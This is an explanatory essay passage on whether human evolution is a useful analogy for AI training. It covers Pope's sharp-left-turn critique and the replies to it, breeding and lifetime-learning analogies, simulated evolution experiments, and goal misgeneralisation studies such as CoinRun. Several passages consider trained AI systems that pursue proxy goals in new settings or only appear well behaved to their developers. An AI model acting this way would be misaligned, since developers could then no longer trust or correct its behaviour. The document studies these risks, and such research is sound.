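Culture would therefore advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

This estimate assumes that one update to a brain achieves at least as much as one generation of selection. Pope thinks it probably achieves more, but nobody has measured it, and the 1 in 10,000 share is a guess. Even if that share were a thousand times smaller, culture would still be about 120 times as fast as selection. The estimate is good reason to think the gap is very large, but it is too rough to support any particular figure.

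On this account, human brains improved smoothly, but the improvement made little difference until people could build on one another's knowledge. Pope sees no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover in AI. Developers spend most of their computing power on one large network and keep its weights, rather than training millions of small networks, deleting them all and slightly adjusting the recipe. They start again with each new model, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only a ninth as much as the newest, so recovering that work would hardly speed up progress.

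Pope says developers would repeat what happened in human evolution only if they built a learner whose own training signal made no reference to human values, gave it about a billion times as much optimisation as the process that shaped it, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to a fictional car maker, EVO-Inc., whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can learn nothing about fuel tanks from these explosions.

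AI researchers have experimented with training on two levels, where an outer loop adjusts a learner that trains in an inner loop. In one method that Pope cites, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer loop, far less than a billion times as much. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly, either by doing AI research or by collecting its own training data. He considers the second riskier because repeated rounds of data collection could move a system's values away from human ones. But he expects both routes to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, and researchers can already run experiments on them.

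Commenters on Pope's essay later asked whether reasoning models have brought back the two-level structure of evolution and lifetime learning. These models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which might resemble an animal's lifetime of learning. One reply was that training can use what the model writes along the way, whereas natural selection cannot use what an animal saw or thought. The model also starts each problem with what it learned about human values in pretraining, rather than as a blank network. The resemblance is closer when developers reward only the final answer.

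### One system or two?

The usual version of the analogy treats modern life as a test of what ancestral conditions instilled in people. Pope objects that rewards and prediction errors train every brain from birth. A child who loves ice cream has tasted it and learned from the pleasure to want more. This child is a new learner, built much like an ancestral child but trained on different experiences, rather than a learner trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a city.

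Pope says that comparing ancestral humans with modern ones amounts to comparing two training runs. He therefore denies that human history is an example of goal misgeneralisation, which requires a single system to face new conditions after its training. A forager who grew up in the Kalahari and moved to a city at forty would be a closer counterpart to a trained AI that has been released.

A blogger who replied to Pope at length in October 2023 was not reassured by this. The blogger argued that if the same inherited equipment produces very different desires when it learns from different experiences, an AI's goals will also depend on the details of its training, and developers change those details with each new model by using new data and methods. Pope answered that the complaint baffled him, because a system's values could hardly come from anywhere else, and programmers choose the data and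 methods.

The two positions are compatible. Human history may provide little evidence about how a trained network will behave in a new setting, but still give reason to worry that a training method that once produced good goals may not do so with new data. The distinction between training and use also matters less for a system that keeps learning after its release.

### Was so much learning going to waste?

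Another critic doubts Pope's account of evolution. Passing information to offspring is so useful that many species have evolved ways to do it without genes. Mothers influence their young through hormones before birth, beavers leave dams behind, and young animals imitate their parents. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same. The critic thinks these mirror neurons suggest that imitation could already carry a lot of information, and so finds it suspicious that such a large gain would have gone unused until humans evolved.

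Pope's own arithmetic implies that traditions would advance 120 times as fast as genes in a species with brains and lifespans like ours, even if its members passed on only 1 part in 10 million of what they learned. This makes it harder to explain why chimpanzees, which have traditions such as ways of cracking nuts, have nothing that looks like the start of engineering. Something other than the amount of information passed on may therefore have been decisive. One commenter defended Pope by arguing that animals' ways of passing on information are weak compared with speech. A dam changes young beavers' surroundings without teaching them anything, and imitation shows how to do something but not why it works.

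The critic suggests that the decisive moment may have come when ideas began to spread faster than they died out, so that culture became an evolutionary process in its own right. Near that threshold, a slight improvement in memory or speech could have had a large, sudden effect. Suppose 100 people know a technique and each passes it on to an average of 0.9 people in the next generation. After 20 generations, only about 12 people know it. If the average is 1.1, about 670 do. The critic does not claim to know that culture took off this way, only that nobody understands its origin well enough to rule out something similar in AI.

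People also disagree about whether AI systems already have an equivalent of culture. One commenter argued in 2023 that a language model that derives a new theorem loses it when the session ends. The commenter said a model needs many training examples before it can use the theorem freely, whereas a person can use it after hearing it once. Others replied that people also forget most of what they hear once, and that developers can make a model's conclusions permanent by storing them for retrieval or training on them.

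### Does the human case count as evidence?

The blogger also thought Pope set too high a standard for evidence. Almost any two events have somewhat different causes, so requiring the same mechanism would rule out most forecasts based on precedent. If civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their fitness, anyone worried about AI would find that reassuring, so the actual history ought to make them at least slightly more worried. Even EVO-Inc. would be informative, because its success would show that a leading company can ignore an obvious danger.

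Pope answered in terms of probability. Let G be the hypothesis that general features of learning systems cause sharp left turns, and let H be the sudden rise of humans. Bayes' rule gives the probability of G once we have observed H:

P(G | H) = P(H | G) × P(G) / [P(H | G) × P(G) + P(H | not G) × P(not G)]

Suppose someone is 50% confident in G and thinks that G would make H certain. If H had only a 5% chance of happening without G, observing H raises their confidence to about 95%. If that chance was 50%, their confidence rises to about 67%. Pope thinks the bottleneck between generations made H nearly certain whether or not G is true, in which case the person's confidence stays at about 50%.

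Pope considers the imagined history of steady progress close to impossible. The blogger conceded that an outcome bound to happen under either hypothesis does not favour one of them, and that people should in that case discuss the mechanisms directly. But the blogger added that most people would not find those mechanisms obvious without the human example.

Pope's position requires great confidence about an event that happened once and left few traces, and the unanswered questions about how culture began make that confidence hard to justify. For a reader who thinks H had, say, an 80% chance of happening without G, H is weak evidence for G, raising their confidence in G from 50% to about 56%.

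Some of the remaining disagreement was about words. Pope's conditions are for repeating the human jump by the same mechanism, and he accepts that goals could go wrong in other ways. He also uses "sharp left turn" in Soares's strict sense, which requires a system's alignment to fail as well. The blogger thought that AI research compressed into a few years, with people mostly out of the process by the end, would be sharp enough to count as one.

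### What each process changes

Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's connections directly, whereas natural selection changes the genome, which guides how a brain grows. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or six billion bits. An adult brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, far too many to be specified individually in the genome, so most of the detail has to come from growth and experience.

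In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) objects to the usual comparison of natural selection to gradient descent. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he prefers to compare the genome to the code that programmers write, and a human lifetime of learning to the training run. In his view, evolution corresponds at most to an automated search for a few good settings, such as network size.

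A step of selection also carries very little information. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky gives the example of two parents who have 16 children, only two of whom survive. Selection has kept one child in eight, which conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates his 1995 result that the information expressed in any one part of an organism cannot grow faster than a certain limit, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. The physicist David MacKay disputed this in 1999, arguing that sexual reproduction allows a much faster rate. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, treats selection as a channel that sends messages into the genome, and argues that the channel's capacity limits how complex an organism's adaptations can become.

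In pretraining, the network learns from its prediction of every word. If a batch of text contains a million words, and each carries two bits of information that the network failed to predict, a single update responds to two million bits, although the network will retain only some of them. Reinforcement learning can be much closer to natural selection, because if the only reward is a pass or fail at the end of a long task, each attempt supplies at most one bit. The difference between selection and AI training is therefore smallest in the stage that teaches a system to pursue results, where the danger of wrong goals seems greatest.

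Another difference is that early humans had no concept of fitness, so selection could not connect such a concept to their motives. A large language model can explain fitness and can also describe what its developers want from it. It learns this mainly in pretraining, before reinforcement learning shapes what it pursues, whereas humans came to understand fitness long after their motives had evolved. This early understanding might help training to reinforce the intended goal, but it might also help a system with a different goal to work out what its developers would like to see.

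Developers have far more control than natural selection does. They choose the data and tasks, and they can stop a run, examine the network or change the reward. As Pope points out, evolution does not intervene when an animal is learning habits that will leave it without offspring.

The two characters in *The Standard Analogy* disagree about how much this control achieves. Simplicia, the optimist, argues that selection rewarded only reproductive success, so many odd combinations of drives could do well, whereas developers can check a network against billions of expected answers, which leaves much less room for surprises. Doomimir, the pessimist, replies that current systems seem well behaved because developers have optimised them to seem that way. He supposes that a good future requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, which a random guess would do about once in 10³⁰ attempts. He expects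 ordinary research to supply only a few of those bits. Simplicia suspects that a good approximation would be enough.

A large amount of feedback does not settle this dispute, because most of it has no bearing on goals. Two million bits about spelling and geography do not count towards Doomimir's 100 bits. Feedback is useful here only in cases where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behaviour, like the mazes with blue doors.

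### Other processes to learn from

Several writers have proposed comparisons that match AI training better on some of these points:

| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Learning in a lifetime | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genomes | Genomes | One brain's connections | One network's weights |
| Information per step | Little, though the limit is disputed | Little, though the limit is disputed | Unknown | A great deal in pretraining; as little as one bit per attempt in reinforcement learning |
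| Can the learner represent the objective? | Humans could not until recently | A dog cannot grasp a breeder's plans | A child can understand a parent's wishes | Large language models can |
| Who controls the conditions? | Nobody | The breeder | Parents and teachers, in part | Developers |

Pope prefers to compare AI training with learning in a human lifetime, and Byrnes uses this comparison too. A brain and a network both adjust a huge number of connections in response to prediction errors and rewards. If the comparison holds, an AI should come to value particular things that brought reward during training, not necessarily reward itself. For example, Byrnes says he does not want to take cocaine, although it would strongly stimulate his brain's reward system. Pope claims only that a lifetime of learning is more informative than evolution, which he calls a very low bar.

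This comparison is also only partly reassuring. A commenter on *The Standard Analogy* pointed out that human nature also includes treating others badly when one has a lot of power over them. A writer who favours the comparison with breeding adds that the brain can reward cruelty, theft and lying, and that parents cannot rewire it, though AI developers can at least choose what to reward.

Byrnes illustrates this comparison with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and sensible drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design, and then leaves them alone until 2025. Ev stands for the programmers, a human lifetime of learning stands for AI training, and Ev's long absence stands for AI systems working things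 out without detailed human approval.

When Ev returns, people still have all the drives she gave them, but the drive to explore now keeps some of them indoors playing video games. Others care intensely about the position of Jupiter, and some take drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. She might be happy with the size of the population, as Cannell would expect, but she is unlikely to have predicted how people live.

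Byrnes uses the story to answer Pope's claim that culture removed the bottleneck only once. Ev has also designed wasps and trees, and has checked on them after 5,000 generations. When they surprised her, it was usually because the climate had changed or another species had arrived. Humans, however, changed their own surroundings, in faster and stranger ways than she had ever seen. The move from no science to some science happened only once, but people keep turning discoveries into further discoveries, so Byrnes is confident that another 100,000 years would surprise her even more.

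Ev might have predicted the direction of some changes. Ice cream, social media and fentanyl all stimulate innate drives more directly than anything in her test environment. Byrnes thinks technology has been less successful at stimulating the social drives behind friendship and love in this way, and he worries that virtual companions will change that. Programmers could look for similar weaknesses in the drives they give an AI, but he expects some of them to be careless and others to face too many possibilities to foresee.

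The story's most important feature is its assumption that Ev never checks on people while they are changing. Developers, by contrast, can test a system before they release it and monitor it afterwards. Byrnes agrees that supervision could make a big difference, but he does not think testing in advance can give much confidence about a system that keeps learning. He says he has observed people all his life and still has no idea what humanity will eventually become.

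One writer prefers to compare AI training to selective breeding, in which breeders stay with their animals, choose the conditions they live in, and decide which of them reproduce. The writer finds dogs encouraging because they have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and release a hormone linked to bonding when they see human faces. Most breeds hardly ever attack people without provocation. The writer argues that gradient descent should work even better than breeding, because breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear. But a superintelligent dog might still be dangerous, since it might want ideal owners so much that it replaced humanity with them.

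Doomimir gives less encouraging examples. Breeders who choose the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop can end up with bullies. Suppose a bully lays six eggs a week and her aggression reduces her four companions to two each, whereas five peaceful hens would lay five each. The bully's group produces 14 eggs and the peaceful group 25, yet a breeder who compares individual hens will choose the bully. Similarly, when experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of restraining their breeding.

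Simplicia replies that these results surprise only people who have not thought carefully about what they are selecting for. Cannibalism and bullying were simple changes that improved what the breeders measured. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir selected hens by the performance of whole groups, and within a few generations deaths fell and egg production rose. If AI training is like breeding, developers should expect a system to become good at whatever they measure, which will give them what they wanted only if they have measured the right thing.

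### Does AI research still need an analogy?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a blog post from January 2026, summarises the argument it opposes as follows: evolution is analogous to the loss function in AI training, humans do not want to minimise that loss, and therefore AI systems will not want to minimise theirs.

The post accepts that divergence can happen but denies that evolution supports any stronger claim. To instil an abstract goal, selection would have to find a genome that makes an organism grow up wanting that goal in any environment, which may be impossible. Selection's failure to do this is weak evidence about whether developers can instil a goal by adjusting the network itself. The human case would be more relevant if developers tried to give an AI its values by choosing only the network's design and settings, but nobody is trying to do that.

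The post's other main argument is that researchers now have better evidence. The death tolls of past wars might help someone estimate the deaths in a future war if they knew nothing else about it, but those figures would hardly matter once they knew which countries were fighting and with what weapons. Broad analogies may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, according to the post, but researchers have since trained many systems and seen how they behave in unfamiliar situations. The post's view is that even poor evidence of this kind is much better than a comparison with evolution.

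A friend asked the post's author for a better analogy, and the author had none. The post compares the problem to explaining rocket physics to someone who has only seen objects move through air. Nothing in everyday life moves the way objects do in space, so the person has to learn the subject directly.

Some commenters thought the post had attacked an illustration and missed the argument behind it. One of them stated that argument without mentioning evolution. When a process adjusts a system with many parts until its loss is low, people cannot tell from the low loss how the system achieves it, so they cannot be confident how it will behave in new conditions without studying it further. Evolution is one case where this happened, perhaps the main one, but the argument does not depend on it. Another commenter added that evolution's lack of goals makes no difference, because gradient descent has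 none either.

This reply applies to any process that selects by results, so most of the differences between genomes and networks do not affect the argument. However, it supports a weaker conclusion than the forecasts people often draw from the argument. Not knowing how a system achieves a low loss is a reason to be uncertain about what it will do, but not a reason to expect bad goals in particular. The commenter allows that further study could remove this uncertainty. Researchers would have to study AI systems themselves, as the post also recommends.

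## Simulated evolution: what selection builds into learning agents

Researchers can't rerun human evolution, but they can let selection act on simulated agents that also learn. Because they can read each agent's genes, see what it finds rewarding, and count its offspring, they can test the divergence claim directly by checking whether selection makes a learner pursue fitness or something else.

### Inherited likes and dislikes

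An animal needs signals it can act on long before it knows how many descendants it will have, as in Yudkowsky's account of taste. Its senses show only very indirectly how well it is doing, but the review *Learning and evolution* suggests that evolution may turn what an animal senses into reward signals that the animal generates for itself.

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, built agents that work this way. The agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in, and walls. Agents that eat enough can reproduce, and those that starve or suffer too many injuries die, so selection happens without any formula for fitness.

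Each agent inherits two small neural networks. The action network receives information about the agent's surroundings and chooses a direction to move. The evaluation network receives the same information and produces a single number that rates the agent's situation. If a move raises this number, learning makes the action network more likely to choose that move in similar situations. If the number falls, the move becomes less likely. The action network changes throughout the agent's life, but the evaluation network stays fixed from birth and changes only between generations, through mutation and selection.

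An agent that inherits a high rating for trees will learn to sit in them, where it is safe from carnivores but cannot gather food. It will have few offspring, so a strong liking for trees should become rare. Agents that rate food highly should do better, although nothing in their networks represents offspring.

Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution were better at surviving to the end of the simulation than populations with only one. They published no statistical tests and few of their settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of agent for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A trial ended when the last agent died, or after 2,000 steps.

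| Kind of agent | Average survival of the population | Trials with survivors at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 steps | 12.0% |
| Learning alone | 1,015 steps | 8.7% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 steps | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 steps | 3.3% |
| Evolution alone | 837 steps | 2.3% |

Combining learning and evolution again worked best, but only narrowly. Learning alone achieved about 70% of the combination's advantage over random movement, even though selection had not shaped what those agents found rewarding. Evolution alone did worse than random movement, perhaps because 2,000 steps gave selection too little time. The design of the learner mattered more than selection did. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, populations with learning alone survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than those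 that used neural networks with both learning and evolution.

Ackley and Littman also ran one successful population far beyond their original time limit. Early on, selection mainly preserved the genes that made agents rate food highly, because agents had to learn to approach it. Later, selection mainly preserved genes that made agents approach food from birth. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, in which learning keeps individuals alive until selection can make the useful behaviour innate. Ackley and Littman credited this effect with the population's long survival.

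The population eventually died out. The researchers attributed this to "shielding", where one inherited part works so well that it protects a faulty part from selection. For example, if agents flee from carnivores at birth, an evaluation network that rates carnivores as good may do little harm at first, so selection hardly acts against it. The fault can then spread until learning starts to undo the useful instinct.

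One extinct population suggests that shielding can make a goal deteriorate even in an unchanged world, because the agents' behaviour no longer depends on it. The story of sugar and ice cream leaves out this possibility. A single population cannot show how common it is.

### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

A critic could say that selection gave these agents a liking for food only because it is clumsy, and that a better designer would have made them care about fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) by working out which reward a designer should choose. They built on a framework that three of them had introduced in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*

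The framework has a learning agent, a range of environments it might be born into, and a set R of reward functions that a designer could give it. The agent lives out its life trying to collect as much reward as possible, which produces a history h of everything it saw and did. A separate fitness function F scores that history, for instance by counting the food the agent ate. The best reward function is the one that gives the highest fitness on average:

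r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

Here E is the average over environments and over chance events within a life. R includes a reward equal to the agent's fitness gains as they occur, so the best reward in R does at least as well as this one and may do better.

Whether another reward does better than the fitness-based one depends on the learner. An agent that already knew how its world worked and could plan perfectly would behave in the fittest way possible under the fitness-based reward, so no other reward could improve on it. Real learners have short lives and limited knowledge. Fitness counts everything that happens in a life, including the time spent learning, so a reward that speeds up learning can increase fitness even if it makes the agent's final behaviour slightly worse.

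Suppose, with invented figures, that an animal can gain one unit of fitness a day once it has discovered how to dig up roots. If it finds only eating rewarding, it takes 60 days to discover this by accident. If it also enjoys digging for its own sake, it takes only 20 days, but afterwards it wastes a tenth of its time on pointless holes. Over a life of 100 days:

Rewarded only for eating: 100 − 60 = 40

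Also rewarded for digging: 0.9 × (100 − 20) = 72

Over a life of 1,000 days:

Rewarded only for eating: 1,000 − 60 = 940

Also rewarded for digging: 0.9 × (1,000 − 20) = 882

The two rewards do equally well in a life of 420 days. In a shorter life, a reward for digging works better, even though the animal will never stop digging pointless holes.

### Worms in a maze

Singh and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated bird in a nine-square grid with three corridors. A worm sits at the far end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when they are on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

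The bird learns by recording what has followed each action in each place, and at every step it makes the best plan its records allow. But it treats what it can observe now as all the relevant information, so it ignores that it has just eaten the worm here and which corridors it has checked since.

The researchers looked for the best combination of two rewards. One was for eating, and by itself it was the fitness-based reward. The other was for doing something the bird had not done recently in that place:

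1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action it took one step ago earns nothing, and one it took 50 steps ago earns 0.98.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

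The bird that was rewarded only for eating usually found one worm and then got stuck. Its records contained a worm in only one place, so it kept predicting another one there. But the next worm was in a different corridor and would stay there until the bird ate it. Random wandering worked more than 50 times better. The best reward led the bird to search all the corridors systematically, and it ate a worm about every 24 steps.

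Novelty has almost seven times the weight of eating in this reward, although it contributes nothing to fitness by itself. Rewarding novelty makes up for the bird's failure to keep track of where it has looked. Without the small reward for eating, the bird would mostly walk past the worms it found.

In a second experiment, an agent had to open boxes and eat the food inside before it escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one rewarded a hungry agent more for opening a box than for being in any other hungry state. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they were ready when the food arrived. Some other rewards led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents did not take the time to eat. A useful proxy can therefore become harmful if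 it is rewarded too strongly.

Developers sometimes add temporary hints, called shaping rewards, that help a system learn without changing which behaviour is best. The effect of these hints disappears with enough learning, so they would not have helped the bird, whose limitation was permanent. Singh and colleagues argue that rewards for novelty or play have to last if they are to make up for a lasting limitation, and a lasting reward changes what the agent ends up pursuing.

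### What the result means for divergence

These experiments support the divergence claim more strongly than the human example does. Singh and colleagues checked a very large number of candidate rewards, and the winners still rewarded something other than fitness. A weak search therefore does not explain the divergence, whereas human motives could be read as a mistake that more powerful selection would have avoided. The result also does not depend on how the outer process works, so it holds despite the differences between natural selection and gradient descent. It applies whenever a process chooses the rewards of a learner with limited time or knowledge.

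The same reasoning suggests that divergence should shrink as an agent's understanding of the world improves. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best by simply maximising its expected number of descendants. Valuing food and sex for themselves is useful only to an agent without that understanding. A system that already understands its developers' goal may therefore need proxies less than early humans did. However, this argument is about the best design, which an outer process may not find. If the process installs proxies while the learner is weak, they may remain after the learner no longer needs them.

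### A reward that counts genes

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, took the opposite approach and rewarded agents for fitness itself. At each step, an agent receives a reward equal to the sum of its genetic similarity to every living agent, itself included. An agent with two living children, each sharing half its genes, and no other relatives would receive:

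1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2

If one child died, the reward would fall to 1.5. When an agent dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with later copies counting for less.

The agents lived in a grid world where they could gather food, reproduce and attack one another. They first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. Once they had enough food to reproduce, they met relatives more often and killed many of them, until they learned to recognise and spare kin. In the last stage, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed their stored food on to the next generation.

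Abrantes and colleagues compared this method with an evolutionary algorithm that adjusted the agents' networks without using the details of each life. Agents from their method formed larger populations and lived longer. When they put the best families from both methods in the same world, those from the evolutionary algorithm quickly died out. The comparison favoured their method somewhat, because the other algorithm was not designed for worlds where several agents learn at once.

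A reward for fitness can therefore work well, but this one required information that no animal has. The simulation compared the genes of all living agents and supplied the reward from outside, which Abrantes and colleagues say is possible only in a simulation. The agents could also observe how closely they were related to their neighbours, the size of their family and the total population. The method estimated the final reward from the prospects that surviving relatives expected for themselves. Even so, in several experiments the researchers used a version of the reward that gave more frequent feedback, partly to speed up training.

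The bird in the maze also received a reward that matched its fitness exactly, and it nearly starved. A reward can match the intended outcome perfectly and still fail if it gives the learner too little guidance. AI developers can supply far more information than natural selection could, but they cannot measure what they care about as exactly as a simulation can count genes.

### When conditions change

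Singh and colleagues chose and tested their rewards on the same range of environments, so they did not measure what happens after a distribution shift. If worms in their bird experiment began to appear in only one corridor, a bird with the same reward for novelty would probably keep visiting the other two. It would still explore well, but exploring would no longer be a good way to find food.

Continued selection can correct such a reward. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a population in a simple simulated ecosystem whose reward functions kept changing while its members learned. Without anyone intervening to correct the rewards, the population abandoned a behaviour that was rewarding at first but turned out to be harmful, and responded appropriately to new items in its surroundings. This fits Cannell's argument that selection can close a gap between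 motives and fitness, but it was the population that adapted. A single AI system would have no rivals with better rewards to replace it, so its developers or the system itself would have to make any correction.

Correction also depends on what selection measures. Selection in that ecosystem was based on survival, but developers choose between AI systems partly by test scores. Eicher (2026) found in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* that harmful beliefs could spread through a population of simulated models when they improved test scores, though these models did not learn.

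All these agents are very simple: they choose among a few actions, and they like or dislike only things the programmers put in their world. They can change one another's circumstances, as the families did when they learned to spare their kin, but they cannot invent a new food or a way to separate eating from nutrition. Humans did both, which is why Byrnes expects them to keep surprising Ev. A grid world with a fixed list of objects cannot show how far an agent's behaviour would drift from fitness if it could invent such things, or whether its abilities would hold up better than its goals.

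## Experiments on trained networks: what carries over to new situations

A simulated bird that hunts worms on nine squares has few abilities that could carry over to new situations. Since 2021, researchers have run more demanding tests on larger neural networks. They train a network under one set of conditions, change the conditions, and record what it can still do and what it now tries to do.

### The coin at the end of the level

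CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on computer-generated levels, which varied too much for an agent to succeed by memorising a route. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

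The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still ran and jumped to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. An agent that could not see the coin would sometimes bump into it by chance, so the researchers worked out how often this would happen. The trained agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would have, so the coin had a small influence on it.

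Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents far more likely to go for it in the new levels, and raising that share helped further, as the argument from feedback predicts.

However, training on cases where the goal and its proxy differed did not always make a network learn the goal. In another game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner. The researchers then trained mice with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner. These mice still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

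The experiment closest to human evolution used a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent did well by collecting every key it could find. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Langosco and colleagues compare proxies such as key collecting to people's concern with food and love, and cite Singh and colleagues on why a limited learner may do better with a proxy than with the real objective.

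The CoinRun agent's exact goal is harder to identify. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which predicted future reward and guided the actor's learning. The critic predicted the most reward at positions beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to its predictions. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right all 114 times it got there, away from the positions its critic rated highest. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies from the same rewards. A developer who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

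### When the skill fails instead

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the clearest cases of goal misgeneralisation, in an agent that nobody had built to show it. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in the right order, which changes from game to game. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. The researchers then gave it a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent skilfully avoided every obstacle as it followed this partner, and it collected repeated penalties even though it could observe them. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

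In another test of the same agent, the researchers turned its input image upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Shah and colleagues do not count this as goal misgeneralisation. By their definition, the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or a suitable prompt would make it do the task well. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal.

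The result depended on which change the researchers made. A misleading partner broke only the link between following and reward, so the agent could still navigate. Inverting the picture left that link intact but ruined the agent's ability to navigate. In CoinRun, moving the coin did not change how running and jumping worked. These experiments show that a goal can fail while abilities survive, but not that this is the usual outcome, because the researchers chose changes that would separate the two. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, and that such examples are weak evidence of how likely it is.

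The CoinRun figures are also limited because Langosco and colleagues measured skill and goals under different conditions. They counted how often agents died or got stuck in levels like those used in training, but they counted how often agents skipped the coin in the altered levels.

An agent can also create the new situation itself, as Byrnes expects more capable systems to do. In Shah and colleagues' grid world, an agent collects apples and picks up shields for protection against monsters. Some agents trained in games of 25 steps, where monsters were almost always present, and learned to put a high value on shields. In games of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents that trained in games of 100 steps had experienced a world without monsters, and switched to apples as intended.

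### Predicting the wrong goal

Later experiments test whether researchers can predict which goal an agent will pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents trained on a single goal object, and others trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that no agent had met in training. Each agent played 100 games with every pair.

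Nothing in training told the agents how to choose between two objects, so they might have chosen erratically. Brown and Young tested this by giving every object a score for each agent and assuming that the chance of choosing object A over object B is:

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two objects with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an object that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences outside their training.

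Those preferences also depended on the order of training. Agents still preferred features of their first goal object after training on a second, even if the second object lacked those features. If both objects had the same shape but different colours, the agents' preference for the shape grew stronger, and they developed a much weaker preference for the new colour.

Brown and Young then built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. It was accurate even for types of training not used to fit it. This is evidence against the claim that nobody can predict what a trained system will pursue, at least in a world with a handful of colours and shapes. But a prediction can depend on details of the set-up. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem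 over a red line 89% of the time.

Other researchers have tried to prevent the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that one agent learned to go for the coin when it kept training in the altered levels, without any information about reward there. Developers usually train an agent to maximise its average reward over many random levels, and a goal that fails only in rare levels barely lowers that average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead trains the agent to minimise its largest regret, where regret is the gap between the reward it earned in a level and the most it could have earned. If a wrong goal earns the agent nothing in a single level, its largest regret is the whole reward for that level, however rare such levels are.

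The paper proves that an agent with the wrong goal can come close to the best average reward but not to the smallest possible worst-case regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based training methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on random levels did, although they did not always find the agent that the theory describes. These methods also need a source of levels that includes the ones that expose a wrong goal. A program can generate such levels for a game, but no one has a program that generates every situation an AI assistant might face.

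### Lessons in mathematics

Researchers can use language models to test the transfer claim on skills that people use. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, which here meant imitating solutions written by a larger model. The researchers then tested the copies on other subjects.

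| Average score (%) | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Conversation, instructions and general knowledge | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

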